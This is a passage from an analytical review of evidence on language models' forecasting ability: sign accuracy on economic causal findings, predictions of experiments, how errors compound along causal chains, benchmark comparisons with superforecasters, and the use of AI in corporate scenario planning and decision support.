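Contamination seems to be a smaller problem in this test than in He's. On 101 pairs whose second study came out after August 2025, the models averaged 72.2%. The newer pairs cover somewhat different research, so the small drop could have causes other than contamination.

Both tests treat published findings as the correct answers. A large project in *Nature* retested findings from across the social sciences, and only about half held up (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*). A failed retest rarely means that the true effect is in the opposite direction, but some of the models' answers could have been marked wrong when they were right, or marked right when they repeated a mistake in the literature.

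### Do the mistakes lean one way?

Wrong signs are more worrying if they follow a pattern. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, looked for a political one. Four models were given each *EconCausal* finding without its result and asked to label the sign a supporter of government intervention would expect and the sign a supporter of free markets would expect. For a minimum wage increase, for example, the first might expect employment to hold up and the second might expect it to fall. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one side in 878 of these, the interventionist expectation in 507 and the free-market expectation in 371.

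Of 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the interventionist expectation was right than when the market expectation was. The average gap in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for commercial models and 14.2 for open ones. The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare but only 1.0 in trade. The three exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better when the market expectation was right. When Lee and colleagues compared findings that another model had rated as similarly difficult, the average gap fell only slightly, from 10.5 points to 9.5.

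This doesn't necessarily show an ideological bias. Interventionist expectations were right in 57.7% of the 878 cases, and models chose them 59.5% of the time when they chose either side. A model that picked the interventionist answer at random 60% of the time, roughly as often as it is right, would be correct in 60% of the cases where that answer is right and 40% of the cases where the market answer is right. That is a gap of 20 points, even though the model favours neither side more than the evidence does. The models' errors leaned modestly towards intervention. Out of every 100 errors, interventionist ones outnumbered market ones by about two for commercial models and about seven for open models.

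Either way, a ministry that asks a model about a health policy with an unwelcome side effect is more likely to get a wrong answer if free-market economists would predict that side effect.

### Predicting experiments before the results are out

Experiments offer a cleaner test, because random assignment shows what caused the outcome and researchers can collect forecasts before the results appear. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the part of many different Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. They compared its answers with and without each treatment, such as a persuasive message, to predict 476 effects. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The version published in 2026 reports that the model's predictions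 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found something similar for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

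A high correlation between predicted and actual effects doesn't guarantee that the predictions have the right signs. If three treatments change support for a policy by −2, 1 and 4 points, and a model predicts 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect but the model gets the sign of the first effect wrong. Its predictions would help a planner choose the best of the three treatments but would mislead one deciding whether the first will backfire.

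Other studies come closer to scoring direction. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of experiments in real settings. According to *The AI interviewer*, the predictions were correct about 78% of the time across 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that accuracy was worse for studies of gender or of non-Western countries. *The AI interviewer* also describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The weaker result on interactions is a bad sign for forecasting downstream effects, which often depend on several changes at once.

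Researchers have tried to improve such predictions by training models on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it hadn't seen, their small model matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than before training and 13% better than GPT-4o.

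People also make many policy decisions in groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o discuss foreign-policy dilemmas, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The treatments pushed the simulated groups in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

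The best recent evidence is Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Economists often register a detailed plan before running a trial. Vivalt gave six models these plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only trials whose results became public after the model's cutoff. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers.

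The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. They gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. When a model gave a wider range, its error tended to be larger. This suggests that when a model forecasts a chain of effects, the width of its ranges can help identify the step it is most likely to get wrong.

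Vivalt's main results measure how well models forecast the size of an effect, not its sign. An error of 0.053 could easily give a forecast the wrong sign if the true effect were 0.03 standard deviations, but not if it were 0.3. Most treatments in the sample improved the outcome or did little, so a forecaster who always predicted an improvement would get many signs right. The models also worked from detailed plans, and longer plans tended to produce better forecasts, but no comparable plan exists for the third-order effects of a new technology.

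### How errors build up along a chain

All of these studies test one link at a time. Suppose that a model gets the sign of any single link right with probability *p*. A two-link conclusion is right if both signs are right or if both are wrong, since two reversals cancel. If the errors are independent, this has a probability of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For a chain of *n* links, the probability is:

(1 + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ) / 2

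To see why, we can score each correct sign 1 and each wrong one −1. The average score for a link is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Multiplying the links' scores gives 1 when the conclusion is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the errors are independent, this product averages (2*p* − 1)ⁿ, and the formula converts that average back into a probability.

Here are the results for two accuracies from He's directional cases, the average for all four models (69.3%) and the score of GPT-5.2 (94.3%):

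| Accuracy on each link | Two links | Three links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.3% | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| 94.3% | 89% | 85% | 77% |

At the average accuracy of 69.3% per link, a third-order forecast is barely better than a coin toss. A model would need about 92% accuracy on each link to get 80% of three-link conclusions right. At 69.3%, about 37% of the correct three-link conclusions contain two wrong signs that cancel out. A nursery manager relying on one of these would be right about resignations but wrong about what causes them, and might try to fix the wrong thing.

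Real errors aren't independent, though. Some links are much harder than others, and He found that differences between cases mattered more than the choice of model or prompt. If a model has a 39% chance of getting the fine's effect on lateness right and a 95% chance on each of the other two links, its conclusion about resignations will be right only 41% of the time. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive directional cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept making the same mistakes.

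A model may also get the signs of several links wrong for the same reason, such as overestimating how strongly people respond to prices or leaning towards one side of a political argument. Two wrong signs cancel out, but three make the overall prediction wrong, so the formula could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for any particular chain.

The formula also allows only two signs, while He's test had three possible answers and *EconCausal* had four. If a fine has no effect on lateness, it can't affect resignations through lateness, and the chain stops there. Models' poor record on non-significant effects does the most harm here, because they may keep adding links after the real effect has ended. A model that wrongly answers "no change" breaks the chain but doesn't reverse it, so treating all of He's errors as reversals overstates the damage.

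Knowing the direction of each effect isn't enough to predict an outcome when the effects oppose each other. The fine might increase lateness, which could lead staff to resign, but it might also raise enough money to pay for their overtime, which could persuade them to stay. Whether resignations rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

If a decision depends on one doubtful link, the safest option is to test that link. A company with 40 nurseries could introduce the fine at 20 of them, chosen at random, and count late pick-ups for two months. Researchers can rarely test national policies this way, so they look for natural comparisons, such as neighbouring regions that adopted a policy at different times.

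Models might help to design such studies, but the ones tested so far were not very good at it. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of the policies behind 744 published studies and asked them to propose ways to measure the policies' effects. The best model, GPT-5.1, since overtaken by newer models, scored 0.578 out of 1 for how closely its designs matched the originals. It chose the same type of statistical model as the published study 49.3% of the time. Dividing the work among specialised agents improved models' scores by up to 25.1%. The scores may be too low, because a design can differ from the published one and still be sound.

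## How do models compare with superforecasters?

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as superforecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The evidence comes mainly from two public contests, ForecastBench and a series that Metaculus runs. Neither includes questions about what a technology will lead to decades later, so the results are relevant to downstream effects only if skill on short-term questions carries over to them.

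### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models only on events that haven't happened yet, to prevent contamination. Half of its single-event questions are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and public databases. The rest are "market questions", taken from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December, and one market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

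Forecasters give eight probabilities for each dataset question, covering dates from seven days to ten years away, and one probability for each market question. The two question types count equally towards the overall score.

Over horizons of up to 180 days, the benchmark's 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), against 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old. The superforecasters took part for nine days in July 2024. Each started with 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question got eight forecasts on average, and the benchmark uses the median.

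Today's systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, and these may be easier or harder. For market questions, the benchmark corrects for this by subtracting the error of the market's own price from the forecaster's error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, while the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, has an adjusted score of −0.022 on later questions, so both beat the market, and Cassi's system did so by slightly more.

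Dataset questions have no market price, so the researchers estimate each question's difficulty from how well different forecasters did on it. The superforecasters and the newest systems answered no questions in common, so the comparison between them relies on older models that answered questions from both periods.

### What happened in July 2026

In October 2025, superforecasters were clearly ahead on ForecastBench, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The p-values for the difference from superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one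 from Google DeepMind.

If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). This result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it. The p-value of 0.14 for DeepMind's entry is weak evidence that superforecasters are still ahead of it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the institute's announcement, in which the superforecasters' median was still in the top row of the table. De Neufville, a former sceptic who now works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the systems are close to top human performance.

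Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported matching superforecasters on ForecastBench, but Metaculus points out that this was a backtest. The July result is more convincing because the systems made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

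Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe Cassi's system in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Most people don't use systems like this. Ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

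The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have published results.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later that the institute was comparing improving models with human performance from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

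The age of the baseline may matter, because superforecasters can use AI too and could be better now than in 2024. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved forecast accuracy by 24–28%. The lack of shared questions is probably a bigger problem, because a small error in estimating the questions' difficulty could easily reverse a lead as narrow as Cassi's.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. "Largely alone" seems too strong, since they could discuss the questions for about half of the nine days. Still, each question had only eight forecasters, while Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that a basic job for a client uses at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. A commenter on the forum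 version of *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model.

Luck could also help the models, because developers keep entering new ones and the best scorer of many will tend to look better than it is. A superforecaster raised this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey about the future of AI. In the February 2026 results, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of those expecting an early win thought it wouldn't mean much.

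Luck may explain some of the high rankings. Four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in mid-April. Luck is less likely to explain 17 systems at once, though some of them came from the same developer.

### Do market questions reward copying?

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and some models mostly repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

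To see how much copying is worth, Dominus calculated the score of an imaginary forecaster who always submits the price. The leaderboard now uses a measure called the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for a Brier score of *B*, so a higher index is better. These are the results for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
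| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The typical model with access to the market price would have scored better by copying it exactly. Cassi scored almost six points higher than copying would have, so copying can't explain its result. The superforecasters saw the prices too (one wrote that 36% seemed about right), so access to them didn't give the models an unfair advantage.

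Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price they were shown. But the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more recent and slightly more accurate than the one forecasters saw, so the figure overstates how badly they did. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than if they had copied the price they saw. Dominus reports that no entry demonstrably beat the market once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters each beat it significantly if tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

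The second row of the table is the most worrying for forecasts of downstream effects. Nobody runs a busy prediction market on whether self-driving taxis will reduce the supply of donor organs by 2045, so a model has no market price to start from. Without a market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than a coin toss. Those models also had no access to news, and many are now old, so a system like Cassi's would probably do better. But its published scores don't show how much better, because the system compares its forecasts with the market price and reconsiders them when the two differ a lot, according to Bastani and colleagues.

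A Financial Times test recounted by Good Judgment raises the same concern. An AI system forecast the US central bank's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did, but according to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market prices.

### How did the bots do against Metaculus's professionals?

Metaculus's contests avoid both problems, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

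| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads in its reply of July 2026, but results from the last two seasons have made that argument out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so there is practically no evidence that either team was better.

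The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots vary a lot in quality. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, so a planner who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect results like those of the top ten bots.

These are good tests of near-term forecasting. According to Metaculus, a typical question in the spring asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first three months of the year. The professionals and bots had 99 questions in common that season, all of which resolved by the end of May.

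### What does the venture tournament add?

Models can also beat ordinary managers by a wide margin on a business forecasting task. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more, with each pair shown in both orders, and these 870 comparisons produced a full ranking. The researchers recruited 346 managers to make the same kind of comparison from the same information, and three investors with MBAs to rank all the projects.

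The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Human rankings scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best person about 60%. Combining human and AI judgements did not beat the best model alone. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro.

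With only 30 projects, a rough 95% range for the model's true correlation is 0.5 to 0.9. But several other models also scored above 0.60, so the advantage over these managers is probably real. The managers weren't superforecasters, however, and many may never have tried to predict crowdfunding results.

The outcome was also direct and quick, because people pledge money to a project and the total is known when its campaign closes. Suppose one project was a camera that lets parents watch a sleeping baby. The tournament would test whether a model can predict how much money the camera raises, but not whether it can predict if parents who buy it will sleep less, or if nurseries will then have to install cameras too.

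### Does the skill carry over to downstream effects?

The scores so far cover much shorter periods than most downstream effects take to appear. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but its first round was in July 2024. The first three-year forecasts on dataset questions can't be scored until July 2027, and the first ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034.

Favoring the status quo works well over three months but can fail over twenty years. Metaculus tells its bots to give the status quo extra weight "since the world changes slowly most of the time". Suppose there is a 2% chance each quarter that a city will close its bus network because of self-driving taxis, and a forecaster says 1%. The error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, (0.02 − 0.01)², which is too little to detect in any contest. Over 80 quarters, however, the true chance of closure is about 80%, while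 the forecaster's quarterly figure implies 55%. The same error then adds about 0.06, three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

Base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before, are also harder to find for downstream effects. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage over people is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. A model forecasting riots in the Philippines can look up years of monthly counts, but a model forecasting how self-driving taxis will affect suburbs must first decide whether the taxis resemble cars, railways or lifts, and its answer may depend mostly on that choice.

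A model might still be better than a person at finding and comparing many precedents. That advantage could be larger on questions that would take people weeks to research. But nobody appears to have tested this for social effects.

#### How did superforecasters do on technological change?

Superforecasters also have trouble forecasting new technology. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

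These mistakes went in opposite directions, so a planner couldn't have corrected them by assuming that all technology moves faster than forecasters expect. The questions were also about the technologies themselves and covered only about three years, so they are evidence only about the start of a chain of effects.

AI forecasters may have inherited the same weakness. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but it fits the earlier pattern.

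An error in forecasting a technology also carries over to forecasts of its effects. If a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving when the true chance is 50%, she will underestimate the probability of any chain of effects that depends on it by a factor of five, even if she is right about what the technology would do.

#### Conditional questions and questions nobody can settle

Forecasting a chain of effects also requires good conditional forecasts, and models have been bad at these. In 2024, Karger and colleagues paired up questions and asked models for the probability of each combination of answers, such as a recession together with a record stock market. GPT-4o did best among the models, with a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better). The researchers estimated the superforecasters' score at 0.076, even though they used a crude method that multiplied the separate forecasts as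 if the events were unrelated.

Alexander reports that the institute tested conditional forecasts again in about late 2025 and found that models still did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Researchers there think AI is still worse at conditionals than top superforecasters, but they expect it to improve gradually. They are building a benchmark to measure the gap, with results due in a few months. For now, parity on ordinary questions is weak evidence that models can forecast the second or third step of a chain as well as superforecasters can.

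Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show cause and effect, as with Bing's market share and Alphabet's value. Alexander suggests that AI could get closer to a causal answer by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ in only one, such as which party wins an election. This would be far too much work for people. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

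Finally, a contest can include only questions that can later be settled. This leaves out many social effects that a government would care about, such as whether people trust each other less. Even effects that sound easy to count may be hard to measure. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast included a warning that the United States doesn't routinely track colds, so a real fall might be hard to prove.

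### Has anyone held the right contest?

As of December 2026, no published contest appears to have compared people's and models' answers to the same long-range or conditional questions about a technology's social effects. The question about colds comes fairly close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one AI system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve, another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. The first AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so the similar answers are reassuring if we want a cheap substitute for a superforecaster. But all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and we won't be able to check them until 2040.

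The same article says that we have less data on how AI forecasters handle "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events". When two systems put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%, its author decided that the question was probably outside the range where they are reliable. He may be right, but anyone could dismiss an unwelcome forecast this way, and without scores on such questions we can't tell when that is justified.

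Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes a larger comparison of forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, although the experts' forecasts cover only six of the main events. Its format would suit questions about technology, because readers can see each system's reasons and later check which forecasts came true.

ForecastBench could also run a small version of the missing contest between models and superforecasters. It already collects forecasts for dates several years away, and the institute planned in the fall of 2026 to add questions about the size of a change. The main obstacle is probably the cost of people's time, which is why Karger and colleagues didn't ask superforecasters about combinations of events. Even 20 questions about self-driving taxis would be a start. Forecasters could estimate how likely a city is to cut its bus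 service by 2029, and how likely it is to do so if taxi fares halve first. Asking about a few dozen cities would raise the chance that fares halve in at least one of them, which would let researchers score some of the conditional forecasts.

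## Do models help scenario planners and the decision-makers they advise?

Scenario planners ask whether an organisation's plans would work in several different futures. They don't give probabilities, so they aren't trying to beat superforecasters. We therefore have to judge whether models help them by looking at the decisions that follow.

### How scenario planning works

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a version of the method from the University of Oxford. One of their cases is Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells income protection and other staff benefits to employers. Unum used the method in early 2025 while preparing its strategy for 2030.

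The first step is to identify the "ghost scenario", the future that the organisation's current plans take for granted. Unum's executives mostly expected existing trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The planners then chose to challenge two assumptions, about how AI would affect demand for workers and how much the government would intervene in the labour market.

Next, the planners researched what might prove those assumptions wrong and held a one-day workshop. Participants received cards with opposing claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or displacing workers on a large scale. They then mapped how events could plausibly lead, through chains of downstream effects, to particular outcomes by 2040. The planners merged similar maps, settled on three alternatives to the ghost scenario, and turned all four futures into stories about life in 2040. Finally, the executives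 considered what each future would mean for the strategy.

Planners who use the Oxford method aim for plausible scenarios rather than probable ones. Ramirez and colleagues argue that nobody can judge which future is probable under deep uncertainty, and that scenarios should make executives question their assumptions. Executives asked for the most likely future would probably describe the "ghost scenario", the future they already assume. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, adds that a prediction presents the future as fixed and leaves policymakers little room to shape it.

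But planners can't avoid probability altogether. They leave out most of the futures they could imagine, usually because they think them too unlikely. A company with a limited budget also needs some idea of how much of it each scenario deserves. It would make sense to write the scenarios first and estimate probabilities afterwards.

One outcome can't prove a scenario wrong. If AI has created plenty of jobs by 2040, Unum's planners won't have made a mistake by describing mass displacement, because they never said it would happen. Scenarios should be judged by whether they improved a decision. For example, they might have led Unum to develop insurance for freelancers, which could sell in all four futures. One good result could still be luck, so researchers would need to compare many organisations facing similar decisions, some using scenarios written with AI and some using scenarios written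 without it. The published cases mostly report how much time AI saved instead.

### How much time do models save?

Unum's team used a language model to find sources before the workshop and to write the stories afterwards. AI also turned the stories into three-minute videos. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 40% at Unum and by 50% at Fazer, a Finnish food company. These figures cover only the last stage of the work, and two of the four authors are managers at the companies. The paper also says that the companies wouldn't have made videos without AI, so part of the estimated saving is on work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

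A study of Siemens's vocational training arm is more informative because it covers the same process twice. René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt, one of whom works there, compared its review of trends in 2023, when people did all the work, with the 2025 review, when they used AI. They published the results in July 2026:

| | 2023, people only | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to draft a trend profile | About 3.5 hours | About 1.25 hours |
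| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

Routine analysis took about half as much work. The whole review still took as long as before because Siemens ties it to its annual planning. Spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately.

The largest reported savings come from an Australian state government's pilot project, described in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* (Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, 2025). Language models cut staff hours by 60–70% and costs by about 60%, according to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from Queensland University of Technology. The summary also promotes the university's services to businesses, and it doesn't explain how the savings were measured.

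Most planners probably save much less time. In the World Economic Forum survey, people who used AI only for simpler research tasks reported working about 10–15% faster. The Australian project had to process thousands of pages of policy documents, and models save the most time on that kind of work.

### Are the scenarios any better?

Only 7% of the AI users in that survey mentioned better quality or scope as a benefit, while 39% mentioned saving time. The cases also provide little evidence of better quality or scope.

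The Australian pilot produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four, which QUT counts as an improvement. But eight could easily be worse, because executives have to remember the scenarios and test their plans against each one. Fazer's team started with about six and dropped several that weren't distinctive or relevant enough.

The Siemens team read more than five times as many reports in 2025 but found only 19% more trends, so the extra reports may have mostly repeated each other. Participants felt less likely to forget something important but found it harder to set priorities, because with more options everything started to look relevant. They considered the AI's trend profiles consistent but said the profiles didn't reflect how Siemens works. Nobody has reported whether the 14 extra trends mattered or whether the eight initiatives did more good than four would have.

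Participants rated AI's value at 4.2 out of 5 for scanning for trends and 1.9 for deciding what to study. The team didn't use AI to decide what to study, so the low score isn't evidence that it would do that badly.

The best example of a scenario changing how managers think comes from Fazer. The company had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. One scenario described a future in which countermeasures failed and the crops Fazer depends on suffered badly, so managers had to consider what would happen to their suppliers. This is a useful third-order question, but the 20 senior employees who spent two days in a workshop on the scenarios might have thought of it without AI.

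Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, tried to compare workshops with and without AI. Of 32 managers at three Taiwanese companies, 22 used a tool based on Google's Gemini and ten used whiteboards and sticky notes. The two AI workshops produced an average of 12.5 strategic options, compared with seven in the workshop without AI, but each workshop produced three scenarios. Managers with AI were also more satisfied with the quality of their insights (4.27 against 3.80 out of 5).

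The comparison group had only one workshop, so the difference could come from the companies rather than from AI. Wu gives a p-value of 0.088 for the number of options, but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 0.28. As with the Futures Wheel workshops, we know that teams with AI wrote more, but we don't know whether they made better choices.

Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* by replacing the expert panel with AI agents. They tested their system on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a long dispute over pollution, largely from farming. Agents representing interested groups reached a decision, and agents acting as experts worked out its effects, which became the starting point for the next period. The system produced two paths from 2026 to 2041.

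The system records its sources and reasoning, so a critic can trace where a doubtful claim came in. The Siemens process did not link AI-written statements to the passages behind them. But Zeng and colleagues judged the paths on coherence and quality, which an inaccurate path can also have. Both paths also assume that the public will resist measures to reduce nitrogen. If the public accepted them, neither path would have prepared the government for it.

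Planners can take some simple precautions. Unum's team asked for arguments for and against each assumption, which is sensible because a misleading prompt can easily sway a model. The team then checked the original documents. Fazer had outside experts review its scenarios.

### Rewriting a scenario under a new law

Models can also rewrite a scenario to show how a policy might change it. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tried this in *Simulating Policy Impacts* with GPT-4, a model long since surpassed. GPT-4 wrote short stories set in the United States in 2029, each about a harm that generative AI might cause in the news media. It then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires labels on some AI-generated content, were in force. In one story, a reader is trapped in a partisan echo chamber. In the rewritten version, she notices the labels and looks for human-written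 articles with opposing arguments.

In the study, 234 people rated 117 pairs of stories. Their average rating for the severity of the harm fell from 3.66 to 3.28 out of 5 when the law was in force. They rated harms to jobs and well-being as less severe under the law, but their ratings for security and social cohesion did not change significantly.

These ratings can't show whether the law would work, because GPT-4 wrote the law's effect into each story. If GPT-4 writes that people pay attention to labels, readers will think that labels are effective. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the stories largely assume the law is enforced. Researchers could check for this problem by having GPT-4 rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas. If the severity ratings fell just as much, the original drop would not be evidence that labels work.

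The method is better at suggesting what to test. Readers rated "media fatigue" as slightly worse with the law, perhaps because labels give people one more thing to think about. The difference was too small to be reliable, but a government could test the idea cheaply by showing labelled news to some people and unlabelled news to others.

### Do people make better decisions with a model's advice?

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment in which 348 people with experience of business strategy watched pitches for two Kickstarter projects. One was a water-filter bottle that succeeded, and the other was a charging device that failed. Participants listed the strengths and weaknesses of each and then chose the one they expected to do better. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model, and some had only three minutes per project. The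 table shows how many chose correctly:

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per project | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Across all the rows, 58% chose correctly without the chatbot and 65% with it. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 18, so the chatbot could have helped a lot. Everyone judged the same two projects. The researchers also told the chatbot to use only information from the pitches, so the experiment can't show whether a model's wider knowledge would help.

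The chatbot changed how people reasoned. Without a time limit, those who used it covered an average of 9.4 categories of strengths and weaknesses across the two projects, compared with 4.1 for those who didn't. But they felt more overloaded and rushed, and they remembered fewer of their own points. Some may have copied the chatbot's points into their lists without using them to decide.

Overconfidence may be a more serious problem. For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the other half could talk to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The researchers suggest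 that ChatGPT's authoritative tone reassured people. The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on accuracy, which depends heavily on how the price of a single share happened to move.

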